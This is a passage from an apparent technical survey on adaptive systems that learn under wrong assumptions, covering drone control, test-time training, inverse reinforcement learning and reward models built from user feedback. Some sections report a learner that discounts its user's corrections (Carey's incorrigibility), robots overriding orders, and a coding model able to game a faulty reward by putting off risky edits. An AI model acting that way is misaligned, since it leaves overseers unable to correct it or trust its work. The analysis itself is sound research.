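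Even in the most favourable case, the guarantee applies only if the squared error in A and B stays below about 0.0003. But simulations of the cart and pole show the same pattern with much larger errors. With test signals and a feature error of 0.05, the adaptive controller had less regret at first than one that learned all 20 numbers, but it soon had more. With an error of 0.01, it stayed ahead for all 80,000 steps, or about five and a half hours of balancing. In another test, the features came from data on five carts with other masses and pole lengths. Their error was 0.20, and the controller again began far ahead but later fell behind.

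### When learning from scratch overtakes

To illustrate how long the advantage can last, suppose the regret is 10√T + 0.01T with fixed features and 50√T for a system that learns everything from scratch (the constants are made up).

| Steps | Regret with fixed features | Regret when learning from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 16 million | 200,000 | 200,000 |
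| 100 million | 1,100,000 | 500,000 |

The two systems have the same total extra loss after 16 million steps, or about 44 hours at 100 steps a second. The extra loss on the next step is 5/√T + 0.01 with fixed features and 25/√T without them. These are equal at 4 million steps, after about 11 hours, and from then on the system with fixed features does worse on each step. An operator who could train the system without fixed features in the background should switch to it at that point.

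Better features delay the break-even point, and the length of the delay depends on how the lasting loss scales with δ. Halving δ roughly doubles the break-even time if the loss is proportional to √δ, but multiplies it by about 16 if the loss is proportional to δ².

The relevant T is the time between changes in the world. If the wind changes every minute, a drone has to re-estimate its weights every minute, and no wind lasts long enough for a small persistent loss of performance to matter. Such a loss does matter in a chemical plant that runs unchanged for a year.

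### Small feature errors when a system chooses its actions

The number of features also matters when a system uses them to choose between many actions. Suppose one action out of a million gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. If each action has a list of about 11,000 features, the lists can be so close to perpendicular to one another that some weighted sum of the features predicts every reward to within 0.1. Even with features this good, finding the rewarded action takes 500,000 tries on average, because each unsuccessful try rules out only one action.

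*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) examines this problem for a learner that picks actions and observes their rewards, a setup statisticians call a bandit. If some weighted sum of d features predicts every reward to within ε, the learner can always find an action within roughly ε√d of the best, and the number of actions it has to try grows only slightly faster than d, however many actions there are. Greater accuracy can require far more tries. With 801 features, about 6,100 tries without noise are enough to come within 82ε of the best action, but in some problems coming within 2ε takes at least 36 billion.

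When rewards are noisy, the regret after n rounds is at most a constant times

√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n

where k is the number of actions. As in the control problem, one term fades per step and the other does not. The feature error now carries a factor of √d, so adding features helps only if the error falls faster than √d rises. Going from 100 features to 400, for example, has to cut ε by more than half.

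This factor doesn't apply to a system that only predicts. If its inputs keep coming from the same distribution as its training data, its average squared error is of order d/n + ε², as Lattimore and colleagues point out. That average can be small even when errors on rare inputs are large, but a system that picks the action with the highest predicted reward tends to pick actions whose rewards it overestimates.

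Long sequences of decisions are harder still. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove that if the feature error is of order √(H/d), where H is the number of decisions in a sequence, the number of sequences a learner must try can grow exponentially with H, even if the learner knows exactly how its actions change the situation and lacks only the rewards. The result also holds for neural networks, because they can represent every weighted sum of the features, so knowing that the truth is near some network's output rules out even fewer possibilities than knowing it is near a weighted sum.

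These are worst cases, though Du and colleagues argue that they are not unusual, since almost any set of features allows such a hard problem. But in these problems the learner gets almost no information about the reward until it finds it, whereas a drone slightly off its path gets a useful error signal at every step.

### Twelve weights in a wind tunnel

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, tested fixed features and adjustable weights on a real quadrotor. Their model of the force that the wind exerts is

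force = φ(state) × a

where φ is a neural network that turns the drone's state into features, and a is a list of 12 weights. Training fixes φ, and only a changes in flight.

The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes at each of six constant wind speeds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. The procedure repeatedly chose one wind speed, fitted the weights a to one batch of its data, and used another batch to improve the features φ. This trains the features to be useful after the weights adapt.

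A drone leans into the wind, so a network can infer the wind speed from the drone's angle. Its predictions would then be accurate in training but wrong whenever the drone leaned for another reason, such as a sharp turn. A second network was therefore trained to estimate the wind speed from the features, and training penalised φ whenever those estimates were accurate. This pushes information about the wind out of the features and into the 12 weights.

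In flight, the controller changes the weights to reduce errors in the predicted force and the drone's path. It also pulls the weights slightly towards zero, like the leakage that limits drift. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in centimetres on a fast figure-eight.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional feedback | 11.9 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 23.9 |
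| Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 22.7 |
| Neural-Fly's updates without learned features | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Neural-Fly with features from another drone | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| Neural-Fly | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 |

The fourth row gives the fairest measure of what the features contribute, because it uses the same updates. The learned features reduced the error by 41% without wind and by 26% at 12.1 m/s, about twice the highest speed in training. They still helped outside the training range, but less. Features learned on another drone, barely half as heavy, worked almost as well. O'Connell and colleagues developed the method and also tuned the other controllers, so the ranking of those controllers is less certain.

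They also prove a limit on the position error that remains after the weights have adapted:

C₁ × (feature error) + C₂ × (measurement noise) + C₃ × (leakage + speed of change in the wind)

The first part corresponds physically to the lasting term in the regret formulas. If no choice of the 12 weights gives the right force, some error can remain however long the drone flies. The last part explains why a gusty wind is harder to handle than a steady one. Neural-Fly's error was 7.6 cm when the wind varied between about 6 and 11 m/s, compared with 5.8 cm in a steady wind of the same average speed.

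O'Connell and colleagues also prove that, for a wide class of forces, a large enough network can provide features that make the feature error arbitrarily small. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training on 12 minutes of flight in steady wind will find those features. It also assumes that the force depends only on the drone's state and a hidden condition such as the wind, so it doesn't cover a collision with a branch.

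### Test-time training

Language models can also adapt by changing weights. In test-time training, a transformer receives a prompt that contains worked examples and a new question, and it learns from the examples before it answers:

1. The system hides the answer to one example, has the model predict it from the other examples, and records the error. It repeats this for every example.
2. It changes a small set of weights by a few gradient steps, each of which reduces these errors.
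3. The updated model answers the question.
4. The weights return to their trained values before the next prompt.

Here, unlike in the last section's tasks, such as recognising rotated pictures, the prompt supplies correct answers for the task the user cares about. Changing the weights also allows adjustments that context alone does not. The ideal learner trained only on slopes of 1 and 2 could never settle on 1.4, whatever examples it saw, but a network whose weights change can in principle move to 1.4 if the adjustable weights affect the slope.

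Wakayama analyses the procedure by treating the effect of small weight changes as linear. The errors on the examples then split into separate patterns. One pattern might be that all the predictions are too low, and another that they are too low for large inputs and too high for small ones. After T steps, the updates have corrected a fraction

1 − (1 − ρλ)^T

of the error in each pattern, where ρ is the step size and λ measures how strongly the adjustable weights affect that pattern. Patterns with a large λ change first, so the number of steps acts as a filter.

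Some of the recorded error is noise, such as wrong answers in the prompt, and the updates correct that part as strongly as the rest. The table gives the mean squared error that remains on the true correction for one pattern with ρλ = 0.2, where the true correction has an average square of 1.

| Steps | Share of the recorded error corrected | Remaining error, noise as large as the signal | Remaining error, noise variance one tenth of the signal |
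| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With noisy examples, three steps are close to ideal and 30 steps undo the whole benefit. With clean examples, stopping after three steps leaves three times as much error as continuing to ten. No fixed number of steps therefore suits both prompts, and Wakayama proves this in general. If the noise were larger than the signal, 30 steps would leave the model worse than no training at all.

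The choice of which weights to update separately limits what adaptation can correct. Suppose two predictions need corrections of +3 and +4, and the adjustable weights can change only the first. The squared error can fall only from 25 to 16, whatever the step size or number of steps. Allowing more weights to change removes this limit but also lets the updates fit more patterns of noise. Wakayama cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that discusses gains from enlarging what a network can update at test time, and a 2022 study by Choi and colleagues in which updating all the weights sometimes made performance worse.

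Wakayama proposes choosing the number of steps by comparing how probable the recorded errors are under the assumptions each number implies, which doesn't require knowing the answer to the new question. To choose the weights, Wakayama proposes scoring parts of the network by how much can be learned about them from the examples and how much they affect the answer to the question. The weights that best explain the examples can be the wrong ones if the question depends on something else.

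The experiment used distilgpt2, a small language model. Each task was to add a secret number to a digit and keep the last digit of the result. The prompt gave ten examples. In half the settings, more than half the answers were replaced at random.

| Method | Mean squared error over 2,000 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| No weight updates | 0.0747 |
| 8 steps for every prompt | 0.0734 |
| Steps chosen for each prompt | 0.0719 |

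The method chose fewer steps for noisy prompts, as the theory predicts, and the differences are statistically significant but very small. Answering 4.5 every time would be off by about 2.9 on the 0-to-9 scale, and the best method was still off by about 2.4. The experiment therefore supports the explanation of how steps work, but is not evidence that test-time training makes a language model useful on a task it could not do before.

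### Letting the features change

If fixed features cause a lasting error, an obvious remedy is to update the features too. A single system may have too little data for this, but a fleet of systems can pool its data. *Regret Analysis of Multi-task Representation Learning for Linear-Quadratic Adaptive Control* (Lee, Toso and colleagues, 2024) studies many linear systems that share one set of correct features but have separate weights. In every round, each system fits its weights to half its data and uses the other half to compute an update to the features. The fleet then averages these updates.

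The term proportional to T disappears. If ordinary operation provides enough excitation, each system's regret grows at most like √(T/N), where N is the number of systems, so the bound for each system in a fleet of 100 is a tenth of the bound for a single system. If the systems need test signals, the bound includes a term of order T^(3/4)/N^(1/5), and halving that term takes 32 times as many systems. Because T^(3/4) grows faster than √T, this guarantee eventually becomes weaker than the one for learning from scratch.

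The result holds only if the same features suit every member of the fleet. Suppose one drone carries a load that swings on a cable, and x doesn't include the load's angle. No change to the features can make this drone's motion follow a linear equation in x, so its lasting error returns. Adapting the features replaces the assumption that they are right with the weaker assumption that right features of this form exist.

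### How much data a larger model needs

Designers can, and sometimes must, weaken the assumption further by enlarging the model class. In *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control*, Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues (2024) report that a network restricted to motion in which the control acts linearly failed to learn how a simulated running robot moves, while an unrestricted network did better. But every adjustable parameter also fits some of the noise in the data.

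The earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x² shows the trade-off. With inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best line has a mean squared error of 1/180. If each reading of y has noise of variance 1, fitting p coefficients to n readings adds p/n to the average squared error relative to the true curve. A line has two coefficients, a quadratic three, and the table also includes a polynomial with 50.

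| Readings | Straight line | Quadratic | Polynomial with 50 coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.060 | 1.000 |
| 180 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.278 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |

With up to 180 readings, the line predicts at least as well as the quadratic, even though the quadratic has the right form. The largest model can also represent the true curve, but it needs 8,640 readings to match the line. After that it keeps improving, while the line does not. If the curve changes every 1,000 readings, the quadratic has enough data to outperform the line before each change, but the largest model doesn't have enough to match it.

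Designers can reduce this drawback by starting the large model close to the result of training and penalising large departures from it. The penalty helps when the training assumptions were nearly right, but it slows the correction when they were badly wrong, as a narrow prior does for a Bayesian learner.

### Confidence intervals for larger models

A flexible model can often adjust its complexity to the data, but its stated uncertainty cannot always adjust with it. Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proved that confidence intervals cannot in general adapt to unknown smoothness, becoming narrower when the truth is simple, and remain valid.

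Suppose a system estimates the height of a curve at the middle of its range from 10,000 evenly spaced readings, each with noise of variance 1. If the curve is known to be a straight line, the 95% interval is ±0.02. Suppose instead that the curve may also have a bump in the middle, 0.1 high and covering 1% of the range. Only 100 readings fall on the bump, and their average has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the bump. A standard test would detect it about one time in six.

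If the system reports ±0.02 whenever the test finds no bump, it will be wrong about five times in six when there is a bump. For its intervals to be reliable whether or not there is a bump, it has to report about ±0.2 even when the curve is straight. A designer can justify the narrow interval only by assuming that there is no bump, which is the kind of assumption the larger model was supposed to remove.

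The estimate itself is affected much less, since ignoring the bump causes an error of only 0.1. An operator can therefore get good predictions from a flexible model but have a poor idea of how accurate they are. This matters most when a decision depends on the margin of error, as when a drone's controller must determine whether the drone can pass through a narrow gap.

### Forgetting

A large network may lose old knowledge when it learns something new, even if it has room for both. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The right answer is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), and weights of 1 and −1 get both right.

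Training on the first input alone, starting from zero, gives weights of 1 and 0. If the system then trains only on the second input, each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, and they settle at 0.5 and −0.5. The second prediction is now right, but the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Fitting the second input did not require this drop. The updates moved the weights to the nearest setting that fits the second input, regardless of its effect on the first prediction.

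The straight line that moved from one range of inputs to another also lost its old accuracy, but the reason was that no straight line fits both ranges. An engineer can tell the two problems apart by training a copy of the model on old and new data together. If the copy does well on both, the model is large enough and the update procedure caused the loss.

Mixing in old data, called replay, fixes the problem in the small example. If the system alternates between the two inputs, the error on the first input halves each round, and the weights approach 1 and −1. Replay requires the system to store old data, which privacy rules or a small onboard memory may prevent. It also slows adaptation if an old answer is no longer true. A penalty on changes to important weights, as in EATA, avoids the storage but requires guessing which weights will matter later. Test-time training discards its updates after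 each prompt, which avoids lasting forgetting but also loses whatever the system learned.

### Losing the ability to learn

*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) showed that networks trained for a long time on changing data can also become worse at learning anything new. This differs from forgetting because the network may lose its ability to fit the current task, which is a problem even when earlier tasks no longer matter.

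This can happen, for example, in a common type of neural network unit, which outputs wx + b when this is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, and a large update leaves the unit with w = 1 and b = −2. Its output is now zero for every input. Small changes to w or b don't change that, so the gradient is also zero, and further updates can't change w or b as long as x stays in that range.

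A network that loses units this way has fewer features to work with, although it has the same number of weights. Its model class still contains the right description, but the updates can no longer reach it. Dohare and colleagues kept networks able to learn by continually resetting a small share of little-used units to random values. The fixed-feature controller of Lee, Rantzer and Matni doesn't have this problem, because it recalculates its few weights from scratch in every round instead of continuing from the old ones.

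### Language models that keep learning in use

A deployed language model that changed all its weights after every conversation would have all of these problems. Users' messages cover a narrow and shifting range of tasks, so the updates could damage skills that recent conversations didn't require. A single conversation also contains too little data to justify changing billions of weights.

Composer is in service and learns from its users' reactions. It pools many interactions into each update, which reduces the noise, and the tests before each release can catch forgetting in the skills they cover. However, a user's correction changes no weights until the next release. The tests also can't show whether the model is slowly losing its ability to learn, because they measure only what each version can do now. To detect that, engineers would have to give successive versions the same new task and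 compare how quickly they learn it.

At the other extreme, some systems, like the one in *Learning on the Job*, store written rules and leave the weights unchanged. They can use a correction in the next task and delete it if it proves wrong, but they cannot acquire a skill that the trained network is unable to perform whatever text it is given. A designer can also combine the two approaches by keeping recent corrections in the context and later training the weights on those that continue to hold.

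## When the wrong assumption is about what people want

A user's correction is evidence that a system did something wrong, but the system still has to work out what the user wanted instead. The drone carrying the open container of liquid, for example, would have to infer from its owner's choices or corrections that a smooth flight matters more than an exact path.

### Inferring values from choices

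This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it needs a model of how people's choices depend on what they value. The standard one is the noisy-choice model, in which a person picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b)), summing over all the options b

V(a) is the option's value to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. V is often a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from the path, and the system estimates the weights.

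With two options, the formula becomes

β (V(A) − V(B)) = ln( P(A) / P(B) )

If a person picks A over B 80% of the time, the odds are four to one, so the model's estimate of the scaled value difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. The standard error of this estimate is 2.5/√n after n choices, which is 0.25 after 100 choices and 0.025 after 10,000.

That precision is misleading if something other than value influences the choices. Suppose an app always lists route A above route B, and users' habit of tapping the top entry adds 2 to its log-odds. A user who picks A 80% of the time then actually prefers B, with a scaled difference of −0.61. The app infers 1.39, and more data only narrow the estimate around that wrong value. If the app sometimes listed B first, the user would pick A only 7% of the time in those cases. Averaging the log-odds from the two orderings, 1.39 and −2.61, gives the correct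 −0.61.

A missing feature has a similar effect. Suppose the drone's owner compares recorded flights and picks those that spill less liquid, which are usually slower. If the system describes flights only by speed and path error, it infers that the owner dislikes speed. It will then fly slowly even with a sealed package, when the owner would like it to hurry.

A choice can also be uninformative even if the system's model of the person is right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action is among the best under two goals, observing it can leave a system uncertain about the true goal, however rational the person is. If the action is the only best one under both goals, the system learns nothing about which of the two the person has.

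### Separating goals from irrationality

The app can detect the habit by changing the order, but only because its designers assume that users don't value the top position for its own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that some assumption of this kind is always necessary. They describe a person by a reward, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer already knew what the person would do in every situation, so that more observation couldn't help, the behaviour would fit every possible reward, because for each reward some planner turns it into that behaviour.

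The table gives four explanations that fit any person's behaviour perfectly, and what a system would do if it adopted them.

| Reward | Planner | What a system serving this reward would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and acts as the person does | Anything, since no action is better than another |
| 1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | Copy the person, including the mistakes |
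| −1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what the person does |
| The person's true reward with its sign reversed | Reverses the sign again, then plans as the person does | The opposite of what the person wants |

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any reward and planner that fit the behaviour can be run to produce it, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanations in the first three rows need only a few more lines than that, so they are among the simplest. The explanation in the fourth row only adds two sign changes to the true one, so it is about as simple.

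Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is more complex than these. It has to specify how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as rational, and people's judgements of that vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. This is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a programming language in which simple operations have short programs. But the problem in the fourth row doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite even if sensible explanations are simple.

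Replies to this argument add assumptions. The weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they get its opposite rules out the last two rows, but not the second, in which the person never makes a mistake. Evans and colleagues assumed that people may have particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred the biases together with the preferences. Another method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. A third proposal treats biases as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this proposal seems extremely difficult to carry out and assumes people want roughly what evolution favors.

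People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

Evidence from inside the decision-maker can also help show what they want. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, its code would show which estimate it used. If she is human, an observer would first have to know what the signals in her brain mean.

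A system that adapts in use therefore can't learn its whole model of the user from the user's behaviour. The designers have to supply part of the model, and their part won't be exactly right.

### Which errors in the human model matter

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong a model of the person can be before the inferred goal becomes unreliable. They assume unlimited data and judge the inferred goal by two standards. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true goal, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

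| Model of the person | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks a best action | None | None; the ranking isn't guaranteed even if the model is correct |
| Noisy choice | Any, as long as every action has some probability and the best ones are always the most likely | Only a wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy, in which the person also values keeping future actions random | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

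The noisy-choice model therefore tolerates much more human error than the assumption that people always choose the best action. But it does not cover the app's user, because habit makes the worse route the more likely choice, and a systematic bias like this does more harm than random carelessness.

An example with three options shows the difference between the two standards. Suppose a person picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. With β = 1, the model assigns them values of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, so the system ranks B above an even chance of A or C, which is worth 0.90. Changing β rescales all three values but doesn't change that ranking. Now suppose the true values are 3, 1 and 0, and the person's mistakes follow a different pattern that gives the same percentages. The system still correctly ranks A first, but it wrongly ranks B above the gamble, which is worth 1.5 to the person, while B is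 worth 1.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reached a similar result for β in a simpler setting. A robot that uses maximum likelihood acts the same whatever β it assumes, because a different β only rescales its estimated weights. A Bayesian robot can act differently, because β also determines how much the evidence counts relative to the prior.

Errors about time and about the effects of actions are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly all models of the person fail both standards if they have the wrong discount factor or the wrong account of how actions change the world. The discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a parcel in ten steps. The parcel must be worth 2.87 to them on arrival, but a system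 that assumes a factor of 0.99 infers that it is worth only 1.11. If the parcel could arrive in one step, the person would prefer it to a reward of 2 now, but the system would choose the 2.

This result is about exact agreement. Skalse and Abate expect that a discount factor close to the true one gives a goal close to the true one, but they did not prove it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, examines how the degree of error in an assumption affects the inferred goal.

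### Noticing that no available goal fits

Milli and colleagues studied missing features in a simulation. In each round, a robot had ten possible actions, each described by ten features with random values, and a person ordered it to take one, with some noise in the choice. The robot used all the orders so far to estimate how much the person valued each feature, then took the action it estimated was best, whether or not the person had ordered it.

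With the right features, the robot did better than one that always obeyed, because it learned to correct the person's mistakes. With unnecessary features, it obeyed more often than it should have but still converged to the best possible performance. With missing features, it obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

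They also gave the robot a way to notice that features are missing:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders.
2. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone.
3. It checks whether those weights would make it choose the same action.
4. If they often don't, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimates.

The check works because some orders make no sense whatever weights the robot gives to the features it knows. If it knows only one feature and has ten actions to choose from, it can explain an order for the action with the most or the least of that feature, but not for any of the eight in between. In the simulations, the robot with this check did better than the one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing.

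The check becomes less effective as the robot's model includes more features. With ten actions and nine features in general position, every action is the best one under some set of weights. A robot that lacks only one of the ten features can therefore explain every order, so the check doesn't detect the missing feature.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate β instead of fixing it. The estimate is high if some set of weights explains a person's behaviour well. If the estimate is low for every set of weights, the behaviour looks almost random whatever the goal, and they take this as a sign that a feature is missing from the model.

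In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model used three features, including the distances to the table and the laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights for these features. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a distance the model had no feature for, confidence was low for every set of weights.

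With a different starting position, some participants who were protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, and from such a demonstration the robot wrongly but confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. Demonstrations from people who took the short way past the laptop reduced that confidence. Demonstrations, like other data, have to vary enough to distinguish between possible explanations.

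A second method handles corrections during a task, when someone pushes the arm. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

estimated β ∝ 1 / (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²)

Suppose that only downward force affects a known feature, the distance to the table. A push of 5 units with a downward part of 3 gives a difference in squares of 25 − 9 = 16. A nearly vertical push of 3.1 units with the same downward part gives a difference of 0.61, which makes the estimate about 26 times as high. The first push was mostly sideways, so the person probably meant to change something else, and the robot learns less from it.

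Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 new participants, who had to correct the arm when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that the person was correcting. In those tasks, estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a fixed β did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to other parts of the task, but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

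Those ratings make sense, because the method keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't supply the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues add that the method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, and that a richer set of goals can explain almost any single input. The researchers also told participants what to want, which let them score the robot but removed the uncertainty real users have about their own wishes.

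### When a learner discounts corrections

If no weights make an order the best choice, the robot of Milli and colleagues never follows it once it acts on its own estimates. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes the general point that a learner that is sure of a wrong model of its user can discount that user's corrections. This requires several assumptions:

- The learner does whatever its own model rates highest.
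- It treats a correction as evidence about some unknown quantity in the model, not as a command.
- It gives no probability to the possibility that the model itself is wrong.
- Its preferred action looks best for every value of the unknown quantity.

Under these assumptions, the learner can only explain the correction as a slip by the user, and repeating the correction doesn't help. Earlier theorems showed that a learner does no harm on average when it departs from a person's instructions, but they assume that its beliefs are correct given the evidence. Carey points out that a wrong model violates this assumption. The examples are small games with deliberately inserted errors, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it would.

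The two ways of noticing a missing feature lead to opposite responses. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys more when it can't explain the orders it receives, while Bobu and colleagues' robot learns less from a push it can't explain. A system can do both by carrying out the correction now without drawing a general lesson from it.

### Reward models that keep updating

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. As the language model changes, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed reward model with one that keeps updating during this training. Both started with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference data, but the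 fixed model gradually got worse while the updated one stayed accurate.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes such a cycle. Every few hundred training steps, the current language model produces new answers, an expert model grades them, and the reward model trains on the grades before training continues. Changing the length of the interval generally had little effect on the results.

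These studies support updating as a remedy for distribution shift, but neither involved live users. An updated reward model follows its source of feedback more closely, which helps only as far as that source reflects what users want.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on data from live users of the Meta AI chatbot, who can press and hold an answer to give it a "Love" reaction. The model predicts whether an answer will get one. Training combines it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness, based on expert comparisons, and one for safety.

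An answer without a reaction counts as a zero, whether the user disliked it or just didn't react. Suppose 30% of users react to 10% of the answers they like, and the other 70% react to only 1%. An answer that pleases only the first group gets a reaction 3% of the time, and one that pleases only the second group gets one 0.7% of the time. A reward model trained on these reactions would score the first answer higher, even though it pleases fewer people, and more reactions would increase the model's confidence in that ranking. The other two reward models may reduce this error, but only where they measure what the reactions miss.

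A deployed system can also choose its answers partly for the feedback they will bring. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) proposes an algorithm that weighs an answer's expected reward against how much the system would learn from the user's response, the same trade-off between acting well and probing as in dual control. This can correct a reward estimate that is wrong because some kinds of answer have had too little feedback. It would not correct the error in the example above, where the feedback is plentiful but over-represents one group.

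Composer, Cursor's coding model, learns continually from users' live reactions. When its reward was faulty, more feedback did not fix the problem, and engineers had to rewrite the reward.

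## Testing whether adaptation has worked

The loss or reward that a system adapts to is a poor measure of whether adaptation has worked, because the updates are designed to improve it. Composer could do well on its faulty reward by putting off risky edits. In the test with blurred photographs, five runs with nearly the same entropy differed by 12 percentage points in accuracy. An operator needs evidence outside the updates' direct control. The table gives an order for collecting it.

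| Step | Which sense of "corrected" it tests |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Keep a frozen baseline, an unadapted copy of the deployed model | None alone; the next step needs it |
| 2. Score both models on the same later data | Good predictions, or good decisions if each model takes turns in control |
| 3. Look for structure in the adapted model's errors | A true description, which this step can refute but not confirm |
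| 4. Test both models on conditions that are not now occurring | A true description |
| 5. Set limits in advance for stopping, resetting or falling back | None; it limits the harm from bad decisions |

All five steps use a measure of success that someone has chosen. If that measure leaves out something users want, the system can pass every test and still serve them badly.

### Scoring both models on the same data

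The frozen copy receives the same inputs as the adapted model. The operator records both predictions before the true value arrives, and only then lets the adapted model learn from that value.

Testing both models on the same readings saves a lot of data. Suppose the readings have noise of variance 1, the adapted model is exactly right apart from that noise, and the frozen model always predicts 0.5 too low. The frozen model's average squared error is then 0.25 higher. Detecting that difference takes five times as much data if each model gets its own readings, because the noise no longer cancels.

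The order of events also matters when a forecast covers many future steps. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested an adapter that corrects forecasts of the next 96 values of a series. They used three frozen forecasting models on five public data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use. In one version, the adapter was given all 96 true values right after each forecast, which no real system could have, so it had already seen 95 of the 96 values it had to forecast next. It beat the frozen model in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and stream. In two versions that used only values already observed, it did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons, and its median error was 34% higher in one version and 60% higher in the other.

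This adapter still helped on four streams after a sustained change in the data, with between 16% and 73% of the frozen model's error. On the weather stream, its error was at least twice the frozen model's. Han and colleagues also tried another research group's adapter, which improved on the frozen model in all 12 combinations outside weather. A comparison with a frozen copy therefore has to cover both quiet periods and changes.

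When a model sets prices, the operator has to test it against the frozen copy by letting each set them in some shops or on some days, chosen at random. Running the frozen copy in the background only compares predictions, and the model that predicts better may earn less. The seller that adapted its price from 5 down to 2.50 predicts its sales perfectly at the new price, while a frozen copy of its original model would predict 22.5 sales when the true figure is 7.5. Yet the frozen copy would earn 25 if it set the price, compared with 18.75 for the adapted model.

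### How often adaptation does harm

Updates can improve results on average and still make them worse in many periods. Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng (2026), in *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting*, measured this for three methods, including their own, CoRE, that add a learned correction to a frozen model's forecasts. They tested all 18 combinations of three forecasting models and six datasets, and let the methods learn only from true values that had already arrived.

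| Method | Average change in squared error | Batches worse than the frozen model | Severity of harm, in squared error | Combinations worse overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAFAS | −0.010 | 44.6% | 0.0138 | 8 of 18 |
| COSA | −0.087 | 27.7% | 0.0127 | 5 of 18 |
| CoRE | −0.117 | 23.2% | 0.0108 | 2 of 18 |

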